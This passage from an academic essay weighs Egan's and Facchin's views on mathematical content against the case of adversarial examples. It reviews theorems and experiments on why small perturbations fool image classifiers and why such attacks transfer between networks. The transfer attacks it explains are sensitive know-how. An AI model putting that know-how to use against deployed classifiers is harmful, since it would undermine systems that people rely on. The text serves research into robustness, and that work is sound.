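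Facchin argues that mathematical contents cannot reveal patterns in this way. Egan's interpretation function pairs vehicles and contents one to one, so any pattern among the contents is already present among the vehicles. This is true within a single system, but transfer is a pattern across systems. GoogLeNet on one computer and another classifier on a different kind of chip may store the same pixel value in physically different ways. A description of the vehicles would include those differences, whereas the mathematical description shows that both networks received the same vector.

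In her 2017 paper, Egan defends a related point against the philosopher Colin Klein. Klein argues that categories covering physically different things are of little scientific use, because discoveries about one sort of member do not carry over to the others. Steel and glass can both be brittle, for example, but tempering makes steel less brittle, and most of what metallurgists know about brittle steel does not apply to glass. Egan accepts that we learn little about the brain from a calculator's circuits, but replies that facts about what each does as an adder carry over to the other.

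An attacker who finds an adversarial perturbation that fools one network can expect some success using it against a network with a different architecture. This is a reason to treat the networks as members of a single category, and the inputs and outputs that define the attack are mathematical. But it does not show which property the networks share.

### A mistake with no miscalculation

The best rejoinder on Facchin's behalf holds whether or not different networks have similar functions. In the passage Facchin quotes from Egan's 2017 paper, she explains success by the correct computation of a function and occasional failure by a malfunction. Miscomputation explains the overshooting hand, but it cannot explain why GoogLeNet misclassified the altered panda, because GoogLeNet made no arithmetical error.

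The rejoinder also makes it unclear whether there is an error to explain. Facchin reads Egan as saying that a system fails when it does not return the value of its function for a given input. By that standard, GoogLeNet succeeded on the altered panda, because it computed its own function correctly. Someone could say instead that GoogLeNet failed to compute a different, ideal function that gives every picture the label people would give it. But GoogLeNet has never computed that function, and people can identify it only by considering what the pictures show. The defender can then argue that content is needed even to describe the failures.

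In a footnote, Facchin makes a similar argument about human action. Suppose someone reaches for a cup and misses, and a scientist discovers that a region of the person's brain miscalculated the square root of 75. According to Facchin, the miscalculation does not explain the miss unless 75 stood for something relevant to the task, such as an estimate of depth. But if the brain state did represent depth, he finds it unclear in what sense it represented only the number.

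### Appealing to an abnormal environment

Egan has an answer to the charge that she can explain failures only by miscalculation, since the visual system does not miscalculate when a shadow looks like an edge. Her 2018 chapter gives another example, the Ames room, which has odd angles but appears rectangular from one spot. Visitors misjudge its shape because it does not fit the regularities their vision normally relies on. Facchin's account of how mathematical contents explain failures does not cover such cases, which the altered panda resembles.

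But calling the environment abnormal explains little unless one can say what was abnormal about it without referring to the mistake. This is possible for the Ames room, whose walls do not meet at the usual angles. It is harder for the altered panda, which still looks like an ordinary picture of a panda. The perturbation is a pattern that cameras do not normally add, but this is not enough to explain the error, since the same is true of heavy random noise on every pixel. Such noise does far less harm than a smaller adversarial perturbation. Classifiers also mislabel some ordinary, unaltered photographs, where both the arithmetic and the environment are normal. Egan can attribute these errors to exceptions in ecological regularities, but she then needs to explain why an attacker can find an exception so close to almost any photograph.

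A better model for an answer is Ullman's theory of how people see moving objects, which relies on the fact that most objects keep their shape. Egan writes that this fact is crucial to explaining an organism's "pattern of success and failure". A scientist can use it to predict that the visual mechanism will do badly with an object that bends, such as a flag in the wind. A second mechanism with different hardware and a different algorithm should also do badly with the flag if it too depends on rigidity. A specific regularity in the environment would then explain the errors that the two systems share, without anyone having to say what their internal states represent.

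An equally good explanation of why GoogLeNet misclassified the altered panda would identify a regularity in ordinary photographs that many classifiers depend on, and show that the perturbation breaks it. It would also have to explain why people still see a panda, by showing that human vision depends on something else. Facchin's argument does not show that such an explanation is impossible, but Egan's general remarks about abnormal conditions do not provide one. Until someone provides one, Egan can explain how GoogLeNet could be wrong without miscalculating, but not why it was wrong about this image in this way.

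### The content of the label and the content of the states

The defender also argued that calling GoogLeNet's answer an error requires content. This is right, but the content may belong only to the label. Suppose a program prints the word attached to the output with the highest probability. The weights and the program explain why it prints "gibbon". The word is wrong because it means gibbon in English and the photograph shows a panda. That judgement depends on the word's public meaning and implies nothing about what GoogLeNet's hidden units represent. Egan allows theorists to use the meanings of ordinary words to describe what they want to explain.

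Facchin could reply that the labels are part of what the network computes. In another footnote, he notes that if a network's function goes from vectors to labels, then its mathematical contents include labels, which are not numbers. But this makes it harder for him to claim that the same error occurs with different mathematical contents. If two classifiers receive the same altered image and both return "gibbon", the error has the same argument (the vector) and the same value (the label) in both, though their weights and the values at their hidden units may differ.

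A stronger case for content would have to be about the states between input and output. In *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, Heemskerk proposes a test for whether a state's content belongs in a scientific theory. Changing the content must alter what the system does in exercising a capacity, such as recognising faces, or how it does it. Suppose a hidden unit responds to black-and-white fur, and someone moves the network to a world where such fur belongs to gibbons. If the unit's content depends on which animals normally activate it, that content will change, and the network will start giving wrong labels. The unit's content therefore seems to pass the test, but Egan would explain the new errors by the changed relation between fur and animals, which she already includes in the ecological component.

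Deciding between an ecological explanation and a content-based one would require a case in which they make different predictions. For instance, two networks might make the same mistake because a hidden state in each represents fur, even though researchers could not have predicted the mistake from the mathematical properties they had measured. That would be evidence for Facchin's view, unless someone then found another mathematical property that predicted the mistake equally well.

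## Why small changes to an input can change a network's answer

The simplest mathematical explanation of the altered panda is that many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014, starting from linear classifiers, such as the two-pixel ones described earlier. With inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_i$, the score is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, and its sign gives the answer. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the score by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$. If no input may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the worst perturbation changes each one by the full $\varepsilon$, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. It lowers the score by

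$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

### Ten thousand small changes

Suppose the classifier has 10,000 inputs and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The absolute weights add up to 100, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the worst perturbation shifts the score by 1. If the signs of the changes are random instead, each change still moves the score up or down by 0.0001, but most of these movements cancel. A sum of $n$ random signs has a typical size of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 here, so the total shift is about 0.01. The two perturbations have the same size in both the L-infinity and the L2 norm, but the worst one shifts the score about 100 times as much. With 150,528 equally large weights, one for each of GoogLeNet's inputs, the ratio would be about 388. This helps explain why random noise did so little harm in the 2013 experiments.

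Whether a shift of 1 changes the answer depends on the original score. If the inputs have a typical size of 1 and their signs are unrelated to the signs of the weights, the score also has a typical size of 1, so changing each input by 1% is often enough to reverse the answer. But if each input has size 0.05 and the same sign as its weight, the score is 5, and the worst perturbation only lowers it to 4. A linear classifier can therefore be robust if ordinary inputs align well with its weights.

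The argument also assumes that a real network behaves like a linear classifier near each photograph. In a ReLU network, where each hidden unit replaces a negative total with zero, this is exactly true as long as no unit switches on or off. The score is then a linear function of the input, with the gradient as its weights. But a perturbation may switch thousands of units, and the argument includes no estimate of how much that matters.

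### Networks with random weights

Mathematicians can explain why small changes to an input change the answer of a network with random weights, which most networks have before training. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) studied ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers and a single output, whose sign gives the answer. They proved that, for any fixed nonzero input of $d$ numbers, one step along the gradient very probably reverses the answer. The step's length, as a fraction of the input's length, is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{d}$, though the constant grows quickly with the number of layers.

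The proof scales the input to have length $\sqrt{d}$, then shows that the output is no larger than some constant and the gradient is no shorter than some constant. If the network were linear, a step of constant length would therefore bring the output to zero. The proof also shows that the gradient hardly changes over such a step, so the linear estimate is accurate. The example with 10,000 inputs has the same proportions, with an input of length 100 and a perturbation of length 1.

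Bartlett and colleagues had to limit how much the layers could differ in width. Montanari and Wu removed that limit and allowed a much wider range of activation functions in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (2023). They needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

Most image classifiers of GoogLeNet's generation are convolutional, meaning they apply the same weights at every position in the picture. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses a different argument for these networks. A random first layer has no preferred direction, so rotating the input has the same statistical effect as drawing new weights. With certain activation functions, half of the rotated versions of an input get one answer and half get the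 other. In high dimensions, almost every rotation is close to any given half of the rotations, so a small rotation is usually enough to reverse the answer.

Daniely's proof does not show how to find the right rotation. In February 2026, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proved that a single gradient step works for networks with smooth activation functions, a fixed number of layers and layers that do not widen too much. The step again has a relative length of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and even a random linear classifier would usually require a step of that order. Both convolutional theorems require many channels (numbers at each position), whereas a colour photograph has three.

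A larger limitation of theorems about random weights is that they cannot account for adversarial examples in the trained networks people use, as Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. An untrained network has not learned what a panda looks like, so these theorems describe its sensitivity to small changes rather than its mistakes. Even that sensitivity depends on the architecture. Bartlett and colleagues also show that some very deep random networks are nearly constant and so have no adversarial examples.

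### Why these perturbations do not transfer

The random-network theorems apply to any two independently drawn networks, but they do not imply that the same perturbation will fool both. In the proof by Bartlett and colleagues, the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.01 for $d = 10{,}000$, so the directions are nearly perpendicular. If the two networks' gradients have similar lengths, a small step along one network's gradient therefore changes the other network's score by only about a hundredth as much as it changes the first's.

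The linear example gives the same result. Suppose a second classifier also has weights of 0.01 or −0.01, but with signs drawn independently. The perturbation that shifts the first classifier's score by 1 has signs unrelated to the second classifier's weights, so it shifts the second score by about 0.01, as random noise would. If the second score has a typical size of 1, its sign will change in about three cases in a thousand.

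Receiving the same input does little to align the two networks' gradients. Montanari and Wu calculated the gradient of a two-layer random network and found that its component along the input is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the gradient's length, so the two gradients remain nearly perpendicular.

Adversarial examples transfer far more often than this between trained networks, so training must give networks something in common, such as partly aligned gradients.

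### Crowded boundaries in high dimensions

Another group of theorems makes no assumption about the network and relies on the geometry of high-dimensional space. Take the northern half of an ordinary sphere of radius 1 and add every point within a distance of 0.03 of it. The enlarged region covers about 51.5% of the surface. On a sphere in 10,000 dimensions, the same procedure covers more than 99%. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use the bound

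$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\, \exp\left(-\frac{(n-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

for the fraction covered, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. This tendency of high-dimensional volume to gather near any large set is called concentration of measure. A result known as an isoperimetric inequality shows that any region covering half the sphere grows at least as much as the hemisphere does, whatever its shape.

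Suppose a classifier labels no more than half of the sphere "panda". The other labels cover at least half, so fewer than 1% of all points can be labelled "panda" and lie more than 0.03 from a different label. If pictures of pandas are spread evenly over the sphere, almost every one is either already misclassified or very close to a point with another label. But if all the panda pictures fall within that small region, the theorem does not apply to them.

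How tightly real photographs cluster is therefore crucial. Pixel values between 0 and 1 form a cube, for which Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem. For L2 perturbations, the fraction of a class that can be safe is at most

$$U_c\, \frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U_c$ is the highest density of the class, which equals 1 if the class fills the cube evenly. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the bound rules out almost all safe images unless $U_c$ approaches $10^{275}$. That sounds generous, but suppose each of 150,528 pixel values in a class is confined to an interval of length 0.9. Even if the images are spread evenly within those limits, $U_c$ is about $10^{6888}$, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

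The bound is also weak for the L-infinity norm, which most attacks on images use. For perturbations of up to 16/255, it doesn't rule out every image being safe, even with $U_c = 1$. Shafahi and colleagues derive a tighter version that can help when a class takes up only a tiny part of the cube, but they find that guarantees for this norm are inherently harder to prove on the cube than on the sphere.

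Shafahi and colleagues also show that having more dimensions does not by itself make a problem harder. If each pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels, the image has four times as many dimensions. The L2 perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier doubles, but so does the L2 length of the image, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the image. Ordinary training still produced more fragile classifiers for the enlarged digits, which suggests a weakness in training. Images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, were much easier to attack than the enlarged digits despite having slightly fewer dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater variety of the photographs.

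### Two spheres and a real set of digits

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested the geometric explanation on data whose correct labels were all known. The points lay on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task was to identify each point's sphere. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. But when they used gradients to search along the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

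Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier is right on a fraction $p$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, the bound is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%. Doubling it would require an error rate below two in a million. They trained networks with three architectures, and all came close to the bound for their error rates.

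Adversarial examples are still avoidable on the spheres. With enough training data, a network whose hidden units square the weighted sum of their inputs learned to separate the spheres perfectly. The theorem shows that rare errors must lie close to most points, but it does not explain why a network makes any errors.

For real images, the geometry seems to make much less of the vulnerability unavoidable. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The set contained 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Geometry would therefore have allowed the network to be much more robust without being more accurate. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*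 (2019) makes the related objection that a theorem about typical points in the space does not explain why natural images are vulnerable if those images lie far from the boundaries of their classes.

Researchers have since estimated the concentration of real image collections from samples. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concluded that concentration was not the sole cause of the vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value could fool the best classifier constructed by its method on 18.1% of images. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) lowered the figure to 6.3% and judged concentration "not an important factor" on such benchmarks. Both figures are for theoretical classifiers that use the correct labels, and possibly no training method can find them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using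 Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the limits on robustness also depend on how the images are labelled, which concentration does not measure.

Concentration does not imply transfer either. Suppose one network's errors on the sphere form a small cap around the north pole, and another's form a cap of the same size around a point on the equator. Most points are close to both caps, but moving towards the first does not bring a point closer to the second. Montanari and Wu add that concentration explains why adversarial examples are common but not why a gradient step finds them easily.

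### The cost of fitting noisy labels

The law of robustness concerns the number of parameters, meaning adjustable numbers such as weights. It uses a function's Lipschitz constant $L$, the steepest rate at which its output changes anywhere. If $L$ is 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2, so a small Lipschitz constant guarantees some robustness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that if a function with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, then

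$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions, a network with 1,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about 100. To bring it down to 1 would take about 10 million parameters.

If each of $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions gets a random label of 1 or −1, the probability that a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ matches every label is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A smooth function is nearly constant over most high-dimensional data, so it is unlikely to match labels of both kinds. Trying $N$ functions raises the chance that at least one fits by at most a factor of $N$, and a family with $p$ parameters behaves roughly like $e^p$ separate functions. The family is therefore unlikely to contain a function that fits the labels unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

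The proof assumes that the data have the concentration property described above. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that without this property, the general bound on how much a function varies over the data does not involve $L$, so the argument no longer connects fitting with smoothness. The labels must also contain noise, because otherwise the family might include a smooth function that is always right. Bubeck and Sellke measured fit by squared error. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work extended such laws to common classification losses.

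Two results from 2026 relax other assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke required weights of limited size and showed that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can break the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that two-layer ReLU networks obey the law up to a logarithmic factor, however large their weights, because each hidden unit puts a crease in the function and the slope cannot change by more than $2L$ at a crease. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, extended the law to data with weaker concentration. The original bound still holds for such data if the number of parameters is not too large compared with the number of examples, but when there are many more parameters, a smoother fit is possible for some data.

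Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". The law suggested that a robust network would need between one million and ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy rose sharply at around 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about three million. Size does not guarantee robustness, though. Peter cites work on random-feature models, which train only their final layer and remain non-robust however large they are.

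A network can also have a large Lipschitz constant even if it is steep at only one place in the input space. Bartlett and colleagues object that a large constant therefore cannot explain why adversarial examples are so common or so easy to find. It cannot explain why they transfer between networks either, because two networks may be steep in different places or directions.

### Adversarial examples and the eigenvalues of a kernel

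*Adversarial Attacks as Near-Zero Eigenvalues in the Empirical Kernel of Neural Networks* (2024) proves that adversarial examples are inputs associated with near-zero eigenvalues of a kernel derived from the trained network. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and Mercer's theorem splits it into a sum of patterns, each with a weight called an eigenvalue. The proof assumes that the network fits its training data exactly and makes mild assumptions about its architecture. In tests with two well-known attacks on fully connected and convolutional networks, the eigenvalues did shift towards zero.

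The theory supports an early conjecture by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are extremely rare even though there is one near almost every test image. The two-sphere experiment shows that this is possible, since its errors were too rare to appear among 20 million points but were still close to random points. But each network has its own kernel, so to derive transfer between networks from the theory, one would also have to show that an input associated with near-zero eigenvalues in one network's kernel is associated with them in another's.

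### Training towards shared weaknesses

Frei and colleagues proved a theorem that, unlike the others, implies transfer. They consider data that form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, each with a label of 1 or −1. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly perpendicular to one another. A two-layer ReLU network learns the labels by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

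In a simplified case, the data form 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions. Every point lies at its cluster's centre, and the centres are perpendicular vectors of length 100. Frei and colleagues construct a robust network with one hidden unit for each cluster, which responds only to inputs near that cluster's centre. Reversing this network's answer at a centre takes a perturbation of length 50. A linear classifier can also label every point correctly, by adding up evidence from all 100 directions. But a perturbation of length 10 is enough to bring its score to zero, because an attacker can push a little against the correct answer in all 100 directions at once.

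Frei and colleagues prove that gradient flow leads to nonlinear networks with the same weakness as the linear classifier, even though robust networks exist. Once the training loss is low enough, the network very probably labels new points correctly, but a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$ can change its label if each label has a sizeable share of the clusters. This length becomes smaller relative to the distance between clusters as the number of clusters grows. Adding hidden units does not help, so a network can have the many parameters required by the law of robustness and still not be robust.

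The perturbation is a multiple of

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j \mu_j,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$ and $y_j$ is its label. An attacker subtracts it from points labelled 1 and adds it to points labelled −1. Nothing in the sum depends on a particular network's weights, so the same perturbation fools every two-layer network that gradient flow might produce from such data. It also does not depend on which examples happened to be in the training set. This fits the 2013 finding that adversarial digits transferred between networks trained on separate samples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, likewise trace adversarial examples to patterns in the data.

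The theorem also gives the kind of explanation Egan's account requires, for a simple case. The trained functions share errors because they all depend in the same way on the arrangement of the clusters and their labels, which is the regularity in the environment.

The same explanation may not hold for the panda, because photographs do not form nearly perpendicular clusters with a single label each, and GoogLeNet has many more than two layers. The theorem also covers only two labels, so it does not explain why networks with a thousand labels would agree on "gibbon".

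## Mathematical explanations of transfer between networks

The theorem of Frei and colleagues covers one arrangement of clusters, but a short calculation gives a rough estimate of transfer for any two networks that have gradients. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the source network's loss with respect to an input, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of the target network's loss at the same input. An attacker who has only the source network takes a step of L2 length $\varepsilon$ along $g_s$. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by about

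$$\varepsilon \, \frac{g_s}{\|g_s\|} \cdot g_t = \varepsilon \, \|g_t\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived and tested this rule in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. An attacker with access to the target network would step along $g_t$ and raise its loss by $\varepsilon \|g_t\|$, so the cosine between the two networks' gradients is the fraction of a direct attack's loss increase that transfers. Suppose the target gives "panda" a probability of 57.7%, its gradient has length 3, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. A direct attack would raise the loss by 1.5 and cut the probability to about 13%. An attack made for a source network whose gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the target's would raise the loss by only 0.3 and cut the probability to about 43%.

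With an L-infinity budget, the attacker changes each input coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of the source gradient $g_s$. The target's loss then rises by about $\varepsilon \sum_i \text{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{t,i}$, where $g_t$ is the target gradient. Coordinates where the two gradients have the same sign increase the loss, and those where the signs are opposite reduce it.

### Two classifiers that agree on 60% of their signs

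The linear classifier with 10,000 inputs shows how little agreement an attacker needs. Call it A, and let B be a second classifier whose weights are also 0.01 or −0.01 and have the same sign as A's at 6,000 inputs. An attacker who changes each input by 0.01 to lower A's score shifts that score by 1. Each change also moves B's score by 0.0001, downwards at 6,000 inputs and upwards at 4,000, so B's score falls by

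$$(6{,}000 - 4{,}000) \times 0.0001 = 0.2.$$

The cosine between the two lists of weights is also 0.2. Random noise of the same size would typically shift B's score by 0.01, so the attack made for A is twenty times as effective.

The attack reverses B's answer only if B's score was between 0 and 0.2. A score of 0.15 becomes −0.05, but a score of 0.5 falls only to 0.3. To reverse a score of 0.5, the attacker would have to change each input by more than 0.025, or just over 0.005 with access to B's weights. If B's scores follow a bell curve with a typical size of 1, about 16% of them lie within 0.2 of zero, and fewer than 1% lie within 0.01.

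Like the two-pixel classifiers described earlier, A and B share a weakness despite their different weights. This weakness is larger when more signs agree. Agreement on 55% would shift B's score by 0.1, and agreement on 70% would shift it by 0.4.

With 10,000 weights, 60% agreement is far above chance. Two random lists of 10,000 signs typically match in 5,000 places, give or take about 50, while 60% agreement means 6,000 matches. If two separately trained classifiers agree this often, something in their data or training must have caused it.

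### Tests on digits and Android apps

Demontis and colleagues tested the rule on handwritten eights and nines. They trained the source and target classifiers on separate sets of 5,900 digits and allowed perturbations of L2 length up to 5. The classifiers included small neural networks, logistic regression and support vector machines, which place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They trained two versions of each type, one with stronger regularisation, which favours smoother functions.

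Gradient alignment predicted transfer. When the gradients of two classifiers had a higher average cosine, their perturbations were also more similar, and an attack built on one came closer to doing as much damage to the other as a direct attack. Both correlations were statistically significant.

The length of the target's gradient also mattered, but only among classifiers of the same type. In each type, the less regularised version had longer gradients and was easier to fool. This pattern did not hold across types, where the logistic classifier with the longest gradients was not the most vulnerable. One reason is that a long gradient may just reflect large scores. Doubling a linear classifier's weights and constant leaves its answers unchanged. It doubles the length of the gradient, but also doubles how far the score must fall to change the answer.

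Demontis and colleagues also measured how much the source's loss on an attacked input varied when they retrained the source on a different sample. If the loss varies a lot, the attack may be exploiting a peak in the loss that exists only in that one trained classifier. The loss varied less for more strongly regularised sources, and attacks made on them transferred better on average, even when the sources had only a fifth of the source training data. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their benchmark on photographs, where attacks with ten small steps fooled the source network twice as often as attacks with one large step but transferred less well.

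The main findings also held for classifiers that sort Android apps into malicious and legitimate, so transfer does not depend on anything specific to images. To avoid breaking a malicious app, the attacker could only add features to it, and could add at most 30 out of 5,000.

Random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, do not fit the rule. A tree's output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and, under the rule, no small step should have any effect. Yet small perturbations made to attack other classifiers also made the forests misclassify digits. In one tree, raising a pixel above 0.002 changed the answer from nine to eight, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Attacks on apps changed few features and rarely crossed enough thresholds, so the forests did much better against them.

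An attacker without access to the target network cannot compute the cosine. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes that security testers instead choose source networks by how similarly their hidden layers respond to the same inputs, but it reports no experiments with this procedure.

### When the gradient turns

Because the rule uses only the gradient at the starting point, it can fail if the target's gradient changes direction during the step. If moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the gradient by at most $\beta r$, the estimate may be wrong by up to $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$ after a step of length $\varepsilon$. In the example with A and B, the perturbation has length 1. For a curved classifier with $\beta = 1$, the error could be as large as 0.5, more than the predicted shift of 0.2.

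*TRS* (2021), a paper about training groups of networks that do not share weaknesses, builds this curvature into its theorems. They concern the probability that two networks both give a wrong label the attacker chose in advance, so they are about same-label transfer. One theorem gives a lower bound that rises with the cosine. The other states that the probability is at most

$$\frac{\xi_s + \xi_t}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

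Here $\xi_s$ and $\xi_t$ are the networks' average losses on ordinary inputs, $B$ is a limit on the length of their gradients, $S$ is the largest cosine between their gradients over all inputs and labels, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either network gives the chosen wrong label on an unaltered input. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive.

Gradient alignment has little effect on this bound unless the attack is strong. With average losses of 0.05, $\ell_{\min} = 5$, $\varepsilon = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $B = 1$, the bound is 3.2% for perpendicular gradients and 3.6% for identical ones. Raising $B$ to 2.3 increases these to 11% and 50%.

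The bound stays above zero even when the gradients are perpendicular, because the theorem allows for perturbations that suit both networks. A step halfway between two perpendicular gradients has a cosine of 0.71 with each. An attacker who knows both networks can therefore fool both with a moderately larger perturbation than one network would require, even when a step along one gradient would do nothing to the other network. *TRS* trained three kinds of group on CIFAR-10 and attacked each directly. After a 50-step attack, a group trained only for perpendicular gradients classified none of the images correctly, while one also trained for smoothness classified 50.5% correctly.

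### How many directions two networks share

A perturbation need not follow the gradient exactly. The squares of a gradient's cosines with any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so if an attack needs only a fraction $\alpha$ of the gradient's full effect, up to $1/\alpha^2$ such directions can work, or 25 if a fifth of the effect is enough. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) used this fact to count the directions that work.

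The experiments allowed perturbations of L2 length 5 on MNIST digits. For two fully connected networks of different depths, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the source, of which 25 also fooled the target. Random combinations of these directions worked almost as well, fooling the source in 99% of cases and the target in 89%. For two convolutional networks, they found 15 directions that fooled the source, and only about two of those transferred to the target.

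Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two classifiers' decision boundaries along a given line. In the direction of an attack on one neural network, that network's boundary was 1.64 away from the input on average, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. A perturbation that barely fools the first network may therefore fail against the second, but one of length 5 goes well past both boundaries. Adversarial training of the second network, by the methods of the time, increased the gap only to 0.63. The gaps were much larger for attacks made for a support vector machine.

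For most pairs of classifiers, the boundaries were also relatively close together along random lines and lines towards ordinary digits of another class. Two classifiers that have learned the same task seem to have similar boundaries in general, not only in the directions used for attacks.

### Why accurate classifiers share weak directions

For linear classifiers, accuracy itself is enough to create a shared weakness. Suppose a classifier gives sevens positive scores and threes negative ones. The difference between its average scores for the two digits is

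$$w \cdot (\mu_7 - \mu_3),$$

where $w$ is its list of weights and $\mu_7$ and $\mu_3$ are the average images of a seven and a three. This must be positive. Shifting a seven along $\mu_3 - \mu_7$ therefore lowers the score of every such classifier, and an attacker can compute the shift from the images without having any classifier at all.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this shift, with an L2 length of 4, on four classifiers. Some of the altered images contained a faint trace of another digit, but anyone could still read them.

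| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They extended the argument to networks, whose last layer is a linear classifier applied to the hidden units' values, with a theorem. The theorem requires the shift in the pixels to also produce a shift between the class averages in those hidden values. The first three classifiers met this condition and the convolutional network did not, although the shift still caused it to misclassify 24% of the images.

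Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved a related result that requires no averages. Take all the linear classifiers that label a given training set correctly, and let $w^*$ be the weights of the one whose boundary stays furthest from the nearest examples. By a standard theorem, $w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label (1 or −1), no $\alpha_i$ is negative, and $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. For any other classifier in the collection, with weights $w$ and constant $b$,

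$$w \cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i \,(w \cdot x_i + b) > 0,$$

because $y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)$ is positive whenever the classifier is right. Moving an example labelled 1 far enough against $w^*$ will therefore fool every classifier in the collection, however someone trained it.

A similar theorem covers two linear classifiers trained on independent samples from the same source. If each is confidently right on 95% of its own training set, and its weights are not too large for the sample size, there is very probably a single direction that works against both classifiers on close to 90% of both sets.

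These theorems guarantee that a shared weakness exists, but not that an attack on one classifier will find it. Suppose the only inputs are the points (1, 1), labelled 1, and (−1, −1), labelled −1. One classifier predicts the sign of the first number and another predicts the sign of the second, so both are always right. Making both numbers in (1, 1) negative would fool both classifiers. But their gradients are perpendicular, so an attack that follows the first classifier's gradient changes only the first number and doesn't fool the second classifier.

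Charles and colleagues extended the result to two-layer ReLU networks whose output weights are never negative. In such a network, the region labelled −1 is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in the region never leaves it. Moving any input in this region far enough in the direction from a training example labelled −1 to one labelled 1 changes its label. If some input could move in that direction forever without leaving the region, convexity would allow every point in the region to do so, including the first example. But that example has left the region by the time it reaches the second. The same direction therefore works against all these networks, though the perturbation may have to be very large, perhaps as large as the whole difference between a photograph of a panda and one of a gibbon.

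With more than two labels, the theory does not determine which wrong label the target will give. Charles and colleagues prove that some direction will eventually raise a particular wrong label above the correct one in every accurate linear classifier, but they note that a third label may rise faster. Suppose a target's scores are 2.0 for "panda", 1.5 for "gibbon" and 1.6 for "sloth". A perturbation that lowers "panda" by 0.5 and raises "gibbon" by 0.2 and "sloth" by 0.3 puts "gibbon" above "panda", but "sloth" has the highest score. For two networks to give the same wrong label, the perturbation must therefore affect the scores of all the leading labels similarly in both.

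### The directions a network uses to classify

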